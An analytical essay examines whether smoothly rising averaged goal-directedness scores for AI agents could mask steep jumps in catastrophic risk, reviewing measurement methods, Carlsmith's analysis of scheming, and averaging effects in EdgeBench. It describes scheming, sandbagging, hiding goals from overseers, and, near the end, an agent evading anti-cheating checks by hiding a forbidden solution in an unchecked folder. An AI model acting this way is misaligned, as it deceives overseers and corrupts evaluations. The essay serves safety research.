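# Whether smooth average goal-directedness scores can hide a threshold in risk

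## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task through a series of actions. Agents differ in what they can do and in how much of it they do once a task gets long or tedious. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, first as a separate task and then as the first stage of a building job. Every model took fewer measurements in the building job, and most then built something worse than they could have. The researchers describe this as a lack of goal-directedness, which they define as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

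Everitt and colleagues mention that a developer could use such a measure to train more autonomous agents or to watch for agents that are becoming risky. Watching for risk means following the score's trend from model to model. The argument that risk may not climb slowly and evenly, even if the score does, has four steps.

1. Researchers score goal-directedness on a graded scale, which gives partial credit instead of pass or fail.
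2. They average the scores over many runs, prompts or tasks, so that each model ends up with one number, its aggregate score.
3. That number rises smoothly, with no visible jump between neighbouring models.
4. The danger depends on something the average does not track, such as whether an agent can hold to a long-term goal while people check its work, or whether it also knows when they are checking.

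If all four steps hold, the average goal-directedness score can rise slowly for a long time while the risk stays low, and the risk can then climb steeply even though the score is rising no faster than before.

No single text seems to state the whole argument, and its parts come from different sources and have different amounts of support. The grading and averaging come from Everitt and colleagues, who score each model on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (full use of its capabilities) and report the mean over many runs. The smooth rise in goal-directedness has less support and is mostly a supposition, because they tested eight models in the spring of 2025 and ordered them by score, but did not plot a trend across generations. Researchers do have good measurements of a smooth rise in capability. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024)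 describes consistent gains on broad tests as models grow, alongside specific capabilities that researchers have found hard to predict.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, come closest to making the whole argument. They point out that smooth improvement in general does not imply smooth improvement on any particular task, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than tomorrow's weather. They also warn that harmful abilities may appear in large models without showing in smaller ones. But they write about what models can do and do not discuss how consistently a model pursues a goal. Support for the fourth step has to come from other work, such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which treats agency as harmless in itself but dangerous in combination with other capabilities. For example, an agent that can also deceive could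 run a long campaign of manipulation.

### Why goal-directedness matters to catastrophic risk

Most machines do not resist repair when they fail. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. An AI system that does not seek power may still do a lot of harm, but it can do only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became catastrophic. Correction is harder if the system makes plans, understands how power over people would help it carry them out, and works against the people trying to stop it.

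Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists several conditions that such a system has to meet at once. The agent must be able to plan, and its plans must drive its behaviour. It needs what he calls adequate execution coherence, meaning that the agent later carries out the plan it chooses now instead of switching to other priorities. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be worth having. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to benefit from stolen computing power. Finally, seeking power must look better to the agent, all things considered, than carrying on as normal.

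Each of these is a reason why an agent that easily loses track of its goal is unlikely to cause large-scale harm deliberately. To do so, it would have to pursue an unwanted goal over many steps, despite interruptions and many chances for oversight to stop it. Oversight here means the human and automated checks meant to notice and stop unwanted conduct by an AI system.

An agent would get past the checks more easily if it had situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether it is being trained, tested or deployed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) requires only that a system know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith also requires the model to understand what the training process will reward and to have a basic grasp of how the world works. The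 difference matters when looking for a threshold because a model could meet the weaker definition well before the stronger one.

Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation, and that companies will supply most of the rest as they build useful assistants. If he is right, a rising goal-directedness score tracks something necessary but not sufficient for the catastrophic scenarios. However, Everitt and colleagues measure how hard a model works towards the goal in its prompt, while the catastrophic scenarios concern a goal that nobody asked for. A model's low effort at stacking blocks may be weak evidence of how it would pursue a different goal.

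### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A clean system stores its goal separately from the part that works out how to achieve it, and he doubts that neural networks need be built that way. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes out of a tangle of heuristics, impulses and local desires, and there may be no fact about where the goals stop and the beliefs or skills begin. He presents this as a spectrum and admits that he is not fully clear on the distinction. Humans are somewhere in the middle. A person can reason through an unfamiliar task from scratch, but can also reach for a biscuit without having decided to.

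Messy agents can still be dangerous, since humans are messy and seek power. But Carlsmith suggests, tentatively, that one kind of dangerous agent may need to be cleaner than most: the schemer, a model that behaves well in training because it has calculated that good behaviour will bring it power later. A helpful assistant can earn much of its reward through good habits, but a schemer also has to calculate whether those habits serve its plan and be ready to drop them when they don't. Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, a system trained to play the computer game StarCraft. It adapts flexibly enough that one might call it goal-directed about winning, but it is brittle in other ways, and it would have to become substantially more goal-directed before anyone could describe its good play as a long-term strategy for gaining power.

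This makes the fourth step of the argument more concrete. Better habits and cleaner goal-pursuit could both raise an average score on block-stacking, and the score alone would not show which had improved. An agent could improve for several generations through better habits, with little change in the risk that it schemes, and then begin to improve through cleaner goal-pursuit. The distinction does not imply that this change would be sudden, though. Carlsmith also argues that where goals and skills are mixed together, turning a model into a schemer might take a broad reworking of its heuristics and patterns of attention, because its goals are not held in one place where they could be replaced. That sounds more like a gradual process than a sudden one.

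### Three things called a threshold

A discontinuity is a point at which the risk jumps to a clearly higher value without passing through the values in between. Hardly anyone needs to claim that AI risk has one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, expects abrupt outcomes. But in his exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he grants that some step of the process is always continuous. For example, the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical.

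Risk is threshold-like if it stays low over most of the range of average scores and rises steeply within a narrow part of it, whether or not the rise is continuous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent at an average score of 0.80, 2 per cent at 0.85 and 50 per cent at 0.90. Even if the risk rises continuously, a developer whose successive models score 0.85 and 0.90 would have no model with a risk between 2 and 50 per cent.

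A trigger level is a point at which someone has to act. A committee can set one on a curve of any shape, including a straight line. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defined a capability threshold as a level of AI capability, fixed in advance, that signals a meaningful increase in risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as responding to specific dangerous capabilities rather than to general intelligence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that trigger levels for misuse risks should start from expected harm.

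The argument about goal-directedness scores needs only a steep rise in risk. Showing that AI progress contains no true breaks would therefore not refute it, and the trigger levels in company policies are not evidence for it. Whether a rise looks steep also depends on what it is plotted against. A curve that looks gentle against computing power may look abrupt against the calendar if computing power is growing fast or if AI systems begin to speed up research. Here the horizontal axis is the average score, and the claim is that a small change in that score can bring a large change in risk.

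Much of the vocabulary for sudden change comes from an earlier dispute about capabilities. In *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolation. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises the pattern as a phase with no progress, a sharp transition, and then a phase of progress. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were metric artefacts, produced by the way researchers scored performance and not by a change in the model. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump. The worry about goal-directedness is the reverse, that a more forgiving measure might make an abrupt change look smooth.

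### Two readings of a smooth trend

On one reading, a smooth trend gives people time and warning. In Christiano's version, as Scott Alexander describes it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whoever can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would already have been impressive. People should therefore see dangerous AI coming, and they would have weaker systems to test and time to get governments involved. Alexander reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast transition at about one in three.

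Google DeepMind states the same outlook more precisely in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Its assumption of "approximate continuity" is that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. The assumption does not extend to calendar time, because automated research could speed up progress. If it holds, developers can extrapolate, and can build tests and safeguards before they need them. They can tolerate some surprises, provided that these are rare, that each is confined to a narrow skill, and that no single step takes a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Google DeepMind also grants a point close to the argument at issue, that some level of "reasoning coherence" might unlock qualitatively different capabilities all at once. It considers such threshold effects the most compelling argument against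 approximate continuity, but expects them to have little impact, because thresholds are common in other technologies and discontinuous progress is still rare.

On the opposing reading, a smooth trend is compatible with almost any risk curve. Yudkowsky complains that people find the smooth measure after the fact. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress never changed. Yudkowsky adds that an agent able to hide 95 per cent of what it is doing has reason to wait, while an agent able to hide all of it has reason to act, so a small gain in ability could produce a large change in conduct. He offers cases like this as counterexamples to the inference from smooth inputs to smooth effects. They show that the inference is invalid,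 but not how likely an abrupt outcome is.

The two camps disagree partly because they are not always discussing the same quantity. Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because developers will be optimising for usefulness, and he allows, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that features of a technology which nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". Developers do want agents that stick to their tasks, but they are not trying to build agents that evade their overseers to pursue unwanted goals, so his reason for expecting smoothness does not obviously extend to that ability. DeepMind's assumption is similarly limited because it concerns general capabilities, whereas Everitt and colleagues designed their score to separate goal-directedness from capability, by comparing what a model does with what it could have done. Even good evidence that capabilities grow smoothly is therefore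 only indirect evidence about goal-directedness.

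## How goal-directedness is scored

Before Everitt and colleagues can compare what a model does with what it could have done, they need an estimate of what it could have done. They get one by giving the model each part of a task on its own, and then working out how well it would do on the whole task if it did every part equally well there. The goal-directedness score (GD) places the model's actual result between random behaviour and that estimate:

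GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return given the agent's capabilities − random return)

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower, and each return in the formula is an average over many runs. A score can be negative, which means the model did worse than chance, or above 1, which means the researchers underestimated what it could do.

### Building towers

The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a text environment where an agent types commands to measure, pick up and stack blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, and the agent is told it can measure as often as it likes.

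In the simplest task, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The sensible approach is to measure every block several times and stack the two tallest. To estimate how well a model could do this, the researchers separately ask it for the height of a single block and record how far off its answers are. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they add errors drawn from that record to the blocks' true heights, pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height. The average of these combined heights is the best return given the model's capabilities.

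Suppose there are five blocks. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average of 17.5 cm. A model that measures well but not perfectly might reach 17.2 cm if it took as much care as it does with a single block. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17.2 − 15), or about 0.68. (The 17.2 and 16.5 are invented.) Its towers are 96 per cent of the 17.2 cm it could reach, but that percentage is high mostly because even randomly picked pairs average 15 cm.

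Three harder tasks work in the same way. In one, the agent knows the heights in advance and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, which mostly tests whether it will think through the possible arrangements. In another, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines measuring, planning and building.

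The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. These were mainly runs by the smaller models, and excluding them may have raised those models' scores, since never finishing is one way of losing track of a goal.

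### What the eight models did

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, although the gap was within the margin of error. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o fell short in another way. They built a given arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to work out what to build.

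Language models often get worse as a conversation gets longer, which could have explained the results even if the models were fully goal-directed. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, though there were exceptions, notably Gemini 1.5 Flash. Length therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the results.

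The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on two cruder tests, which looked at whether a model rebuilds a fallen tower and how many times it measures a single block. The researchers read this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They may be right, but some agreement between the four tasks is to be expected because they share an environment and several subtasks. The researchers would like to see models tested on hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

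Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when prompted to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of what it could have achieved.

Using subtasks to measure capability can inflate goal-directedness scores. If a model makes less than its full effort even when its only job is to measure one block, the researchers will record larger errors, underestimate what it could do and score it too high. They plausibly assume that a short task needs less goal-directedness than a long one. But they also treat the number of measurements in this same subtask as a sign of goal-directedness, and the models differed on it. The capability estimates therefore probably reflect some lack of effort, and the true differences between models may be larger than the differences in their scores.

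### The effect of dividing by capability

The score measures the share of its possible gain over chance that an agent achieves, not the size of that gain. Rearranging the formula gives the size, which is the agent's goal-directedness multiplied by the largest gain over chance it could have made. In a trading task, for example, suppose one model could make at most £100 more than a random trader and makes £70 more, while its successor could make £1,000 more and makes £700 more. Both models score 0.7. If the successor made only £500 more, its score would fall to 0.5, even though its gain over the random trader would be about seven times the older model's.

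Everitt and colleagues deliberately divide by capability, as a measure of effort should. But this seriously limits the score's use for detecting danger, because the harm an agent can do depends on what it can bring about. If a new model abruptly gains an important skill and uses it as fully as its predecessor used lesser skills, the numerator and denominator grow together and the score stays the same. A jump in capability can therefore fail to show up in the score even before anyone averages over tasks.

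The same formula also counts against one simple version of the threshold argument. For a given level of capability, the return rises in proportion to the score, so greater goal-directedness cannot produce a sudden jump in the return on the scored task. An agent that goes from 0.7 to 1 improves its margin over chance by 43 per cent, and can't improve it further. If greater goal-directedness produces a sudden jump in risk, the cause must be how returns turn into harm, or tasks that work differently, such as those where one mistake in a long series makes the whole task fail.

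In the short forum post *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind), a commentator suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. An unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign, but only if the model hides its ability on the whole task and not on the subtasks. If it also did badly on the subtasks, the researchers would lower their estimate of its capability, and its score could look normal.

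### Inferring goals from behaviour

Other researchers have tried to score goal-directedness without first measuring capability. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when that helps predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming it is pursuing a certain goal than by guessing at random.

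In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The researchers imagine a range of mice that all want the cheese but differ in how reliably they go for it, and are otherwise as random as possible. In this simple case, the probability of each move is proportional to exp(β × utility), where utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and β represents the mouse's reliability. The researchers then pick the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best fit has β = log 2 and gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

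On this measure, a mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time and could get it every time scores 28 per cent of the maximum. On the formula that Everitt and colleagues use, the same mouse would score 0.6. Improving from 80 to 100 per cent is therefore a much bigger step on this measure than on theirs, although the behaviour is the same. Anyone who claims that risk rises steeply within a narrow range of scores needs to say which score they mean.

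The two measures also differ in what they count as goal-directed. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable if the cheese is treated as something to avoid. An incompetent agent scores low even if it is trying its best. The maximum score grows with the number of choices, so a mediocre agent on a long task can outscore a perfect one on a short task. This makes raw scores unsuitable for averaging.

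The advantage of this approach is that it can look for goals nobody specified. MacDermott and colleagues search many possible goals for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. They tried this in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal area without being blown over a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The search still gave a high score, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

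They also prove that if an agent can influence next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's outcome. A short test could therefore pick up signs of a long-term goal, if the researchers measure the right things. The reverse does not hold, since an agent that is strongly directed at tomorrow's state may not care about next week at all.

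Choosing what to measure is difficult. An agent's score may be misleadingly low if researchers leave out what the agent is pursuing. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if one different choice early on takes them to different parts of the environment. The method has only worked on small problems so far, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that it may require too much computation on large ones.

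*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure meant to be easier to compute. It compares two ways an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) might have arisen. The first is drawing a policy at random, and the second is drawing a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is close to optimal for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second origin is more likely than the first. The paper also uses a stricter version in which only a few states carry any reward, since an agent needs to look further ahead when rewards are sparse.

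They train a classifier to predict where a policy came from, instead of calculating these probabilities directly. If the two origins are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns a probability *p* to the goal-directed one, the score is *p* / (1 − *p*). Like the mouse's score, it magnifies differences at the top of the scale, so raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score from 9 to 99.

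In randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to whether a policy was goal-directed was whether it ever stayed in the same state. Goal-directed policies did this less and kept more of the environment within reach, a pattern that other researchers have linked to power-seeking. Xu and Rivera then applied the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned versions of it on mathematical problems, some with feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others with feedback on only one or ten tokens. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell these versions apart, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the training leaves recognisable traces, but not that the classifier can detect a goal, because training a model on sparse feedback may or may not make it more far-sighted.

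### An agent with a map

All of these behavioural methods struggle to separate an agent that isn't trying from one that is mistaken about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate around walls to a goal square on grids of different sizes. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time.

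The score was per-action accuracy, the share of the model's moves that were the best available. It fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open grids to 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task's difficulty and not to quirks of the layout.

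The researchers then trained a small network to decode the model's map of the grid from its internal activations. The decoded map had the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but many of the walls wrong. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often pursuing its goal sensibly using an inaccurate map. Some of this agreement must be luck, because several moves can be equally good on the same grid. Across all moves, the decoded map was also generally a slightly worse guide to the model's behaviour than the real grid. Even so, a purely behavioural score that did not correct for capability would count all of these mistakes against the model's goal-directedness.

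Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless key would distract the model. The model succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. But with the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. They suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth having, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

Another test offered two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model made a slightly higher share of correct moves with the key there than without it (76.0 against 74.3 per cent), but reached the goal less often (71.4 against 75.5 per cent). Both differences are small for about a hundred pairs of runs and could easily be due to chance, but they illustrate how an average over steps can rise while the outcome people care about gets worse. This can happen when an agent makes good moves for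 most of a run and then gets stuck, which barely affects its average accuracy but means that it fails.

### What the scores leave out

The dangerous agent in the previous section holds on to an unwanted goal for a long time while people try to catch it, and the existing tests contain very little of this. Even in Blocksworld, the model may have goals besides the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers also train models to be helpful, to keep answers short and to finish promptly. Any of these goals could compete with careful measuring, so a model that takes one measurement and moves on may be strongly directed towards brevity.

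Their tasks last around a hundred steps at most. The falling tower and the random actions set the agent back, but Blocksworld has no opponent to work against the agent or adapt to it. Nobody checks the agent's work for misconduct, so the tests cannot show whether it would behave differently if it thought it was unobserved. Arghal and colleagues add that an agent with a hidden goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, to serve that goal. Its behavioural score would then result from its strategy.

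*Technical Report* (2025) describes a study of goal drift in which agents traded stocks in a simulation while researchers exposed them to competing objectives. Every agent drifted from its original goal to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal over as many as 100,000 tokens of text, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents were more likely to drift by failing to act, for instance by not selling stocks that no longer suited their goal, than by making bad trades. The study comes closer than Blocksworld to testing persistence under pressure, although the goal still comes from the prompt and the pressure does not come from anyone trying to trick the agent.

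### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One reason they give is that behaviour never determines exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Changing the situation could help tell these apart, but there will always be finer distinctions that the new test doesn't settle.

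They also argue that the answer depends on how researchers model the situation. If both of the mouse's paths lead into the same black hole, wandering at random is indistinguishable from trying to reach it, and the choice of formal model determines whether the mouse counts as goal-directed. Adding a second mouse quickly makes the calculations unmanageable, because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do. Similarly, the best move for an agent under oversight depends on what its overseers will do.

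They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because different systems can realise the same goal in completely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map and traces of upcoming moves from the activations of a single model, which is a more modest aim than finding a signature of a goal across many networks.

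Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a model the researcher has chosen. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, because Dennett's approach already treats goals as a way of predicting behaviour.

The best reply is that a score can be useful even if it doesn't reveal the model's inner nature. In Blocksworld the researchers choose the goal and define the return before the test begins, so they don't need to ask whether the model "really" wants a tall tower or something slightly different. The score is useful if it predicts how the model will behave elsewhere, and the similar ordering across tasks is some evidence that it does. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools in suitable settings. They also grant that comparing a model with its own capabilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, could resolve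 some of their problem cases.

This seems to me a good defence only of scores for goals that somebody has specified. The catastrophic scenarios involve goals that nobody specified, so researchers would have to guess at candidates and would again face the question of what exactly the agent wants.

### Is there a trend?

No one seems to have published goal-directedness scores across generations of models. Arghal and colleagues studied a single model, and the experiments in the two 2024 papers tested scoring methods.

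Everitt and colleagues come closest to showing whether goal-directedness rises smoothly from older to newer models. They tested eight models from three developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two of the newer models scored highest, which suggests a rise, but the older Gemini 1.5 Pro also came closer to full goal-directedness than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Eight models are too few to show whether any rise was smooth. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies, so it is unknown how they would have scored.

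Repeating the test on newer models might not help much. The commentator in *GDM paper* points out that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 already score above 95 per cent, and GPT-4 above 70, so the test cannot show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. Later models could gain less than five percentage points, even if they were far better at pursuing goals in harder settings. The commentator also suspects that scheming needs a qualitatively different kind of goal-directedness, which involves reasoning about means and ends and which a block-stacking test would not measure.

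Indirect evidence suggests that newer models are more goal-directed. Every agent in *Technical Report* drifted from its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a stock-trading simulation, and most of them resisted the usual kinds of pressure. But the same models often drifted when given a record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, copying its behaviour instead of correcting it. Two studies cannot show the shape of a trend, and the second suggests that how goal-directed a model appears can depend heavily on the kind of pressure.

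*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a trend with model size, but in the coherence of preferences rather than in goal-directedness. When models chose between pairs of outcomes, a single utility function predicted the choices steadily better as models grew. The chance of a circular preference (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell sharply, to below 1 per cent in the largest models. Consistent answers to hypothetical questions may be a precondition for pursuing a goal consistently, but a model with coherent preferences can still stop measuring after one try when a task calls for repeated measurements.

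Longer series of measurements exist for time horizons, the length of task that agents can complete, but these mix goal-directedness with capability. Goal-directedness may not rise with capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build almost perfectly when building was their only task, yet they scored lower on goal-directedness than models that were less skilled at building. To find out whether goal-directedness rises smoothly, researchers would need to apply the same method to several generations of models, using a harder set of tasks.

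## How averaging over tasks hides jumps in single tasks

Even if researchers tested several generations of models on a harder set of tasks and the average score rose smoothly, they would still know little about any single task. Scores on individual tasks could jump at different generations, and the average could still rise smoothly.

Write f₁(s) for a model's score on the first task when the model has scale s (the computing power that went into training it, for example), f₂(s) for its score on the second task, and so on. The aggregate score over n tasks is

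A(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

The weights w add up to 1, so each is 1/n if all n tasks count equally. When the score on one task jumps from 0 to 1 and the other scores don't change, the average rises by only that task's weight.

### A hundred tasks

A hypothetical test has 100 equally weighted tasks. Models always fail the first task below scale 1 and always pass it from scale 1 up. The second task switches from failure to success at scale 2, the third at scale 3, and so on up to 100. The average score rises in steps of one percentage point, which looks almost like a straight line on a graph.

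Suppose task 73 is the dangerous one, such as keeping a hidden project going for a week while people check the agent's work. A model at scale 72 never manages it and a model at scale 73 always does, but the average rises only from 72 to 73 per cent. A developer who releases models at scales 60, 70 and 80 will see averages of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and can't tell from those figures that the dangerous ability appeared between the second and third models.

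The same straight line would appear if all 100 tasks improved gradually and together, so we can't tell from the average which is happening. If each task jumps at its own threshold, the average is the share of tasks whose threshold the model has passed. Its shape then depends on how the thresholds are spread out, however steep each jump is. Test designers often include tasks from easy to very hard to separate weak models from strong ones, so a smooth average may partly reflect their choice of tasks.

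The average can jump by 20 points only if tasks with a combined weight of at least 0.2 improve at the same time. If there is no such jump, then tasks with that much weight did not all switch from failure to success at once, unless other tasks got worse at the same time. A jump in one task is also easier to see in the average of a small test than a large one. Blocksworld has four tasks, so a complete jump in one of them would move their average by 25 points. But a task that isn't on the test has a weight of zero, and the existing tests of goal-directedness contain nothing like task 73.

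Sampling error makes a one-point step even harder to see. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on each task, which would mean 3,000 runs per model for 100 tasks. If every run scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√3000, or about 0.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two models can reach 1.3 points. A one-point rise could easily be chance. On task 73 alone, the standard error is at most 9 points and the jump is 100 points, so anyone who looked at the tasks one by one would notice it. Extra runs would make the average more precise, but a one-point rise could still come from either one task jumping 100 points or a hundred tasks improving by one point each.

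### Jagged tasks and a smooth average in EdgeBench

Real agents can produce curves like these. *EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, tested agents on 134 long tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Five agents (based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1) each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. In all, the researchers analysed about 38,000 hours of agents at work. An agent could submit its work repeatedly and learn from the feedback, and its score at any moment was its best so far.

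The agents improved steadily on some tasks, but on others they made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions, only 27 of which raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. In the fifth hour it concentrated on its main bottleneck, and its score on that part of the task rose from 64 to 89. That part counts for 30 per cent of the task, so the task score rose by about 7 points. This gain adds less than 0.06 points to the average over all 134 tasks.

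The averages are remarkably smooth. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average score of 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. The researchers fitted each agent's average with a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the score at which the agent would level off, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway to that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The fit had an R² of at least 0.997 for every agent, where 1 would be perfect. A curve fitted to only the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the run with a typical error of less than one point.

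The best evidence that averaging causes the smoothness is that the fit's error falls steadily as tasks are added, from one task to all 134. Part of the smoothness comes from the scoring, because a best-so-far score can never go down. The formula has less support than the R² suggests, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39.

The researchers also offer a theorem to explain the shape. They treat a task as a collection of small units of score, each either locked or unlocked. Unlocked units help unlock others, much as getting a program to run makes it possible to start debugging it. If this help spreads evenly enough through the task, expected progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the score already unlocked. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because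 little is left to gain. This produces an S-curve, but a task with only a few large units moves along the curve in jumps. According to the theorem, the average over more and more tasks approaches a single smooth S-curve, provided that the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds and that the jumps are small on average.

That last condition is stronger than it looks, because in the proof it makes the typical task closely follow a smooth curve of its own and leaves only a small minority jagged. So the theorem explains why the average has this particular shape, but it doesn't quite show that averaging turns jagged curves into a smooth one. A more ordinary argument does show this. If the tasks run separately and the jumps come at unrelated moments, early jumps on some tasks offset late ones on others, and the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With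 134 tasks it is at most 0.5/√134, or about 4.3 points, however jagged the single curves are.

Nor does an average need similar midpoints to be smooth. The hundred tasks above have completely different ones. An equation in the ByteDance paper helps to separate the two cases:

average of x(1 − x) = A(1 − A) − variance of x between tasks

The average A is 0.5 both when every task is half done and when half the tasks are finished and the other half untouched. In the first case, the variance between tasks is zero. In the second, the variance is 0.25, the right-hand side is zero, and no task is partly done.

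Some of the jumps were more worrying. During the benchmark's development, one agent discovered that the anti-cheating checks skipped a folder, so it moved a forbidden solution there. It scored 0.98, while the best attempt by the intended route scored 0.12. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such exploits, so the official averages exclude this result, which would have added about 0.6 points.

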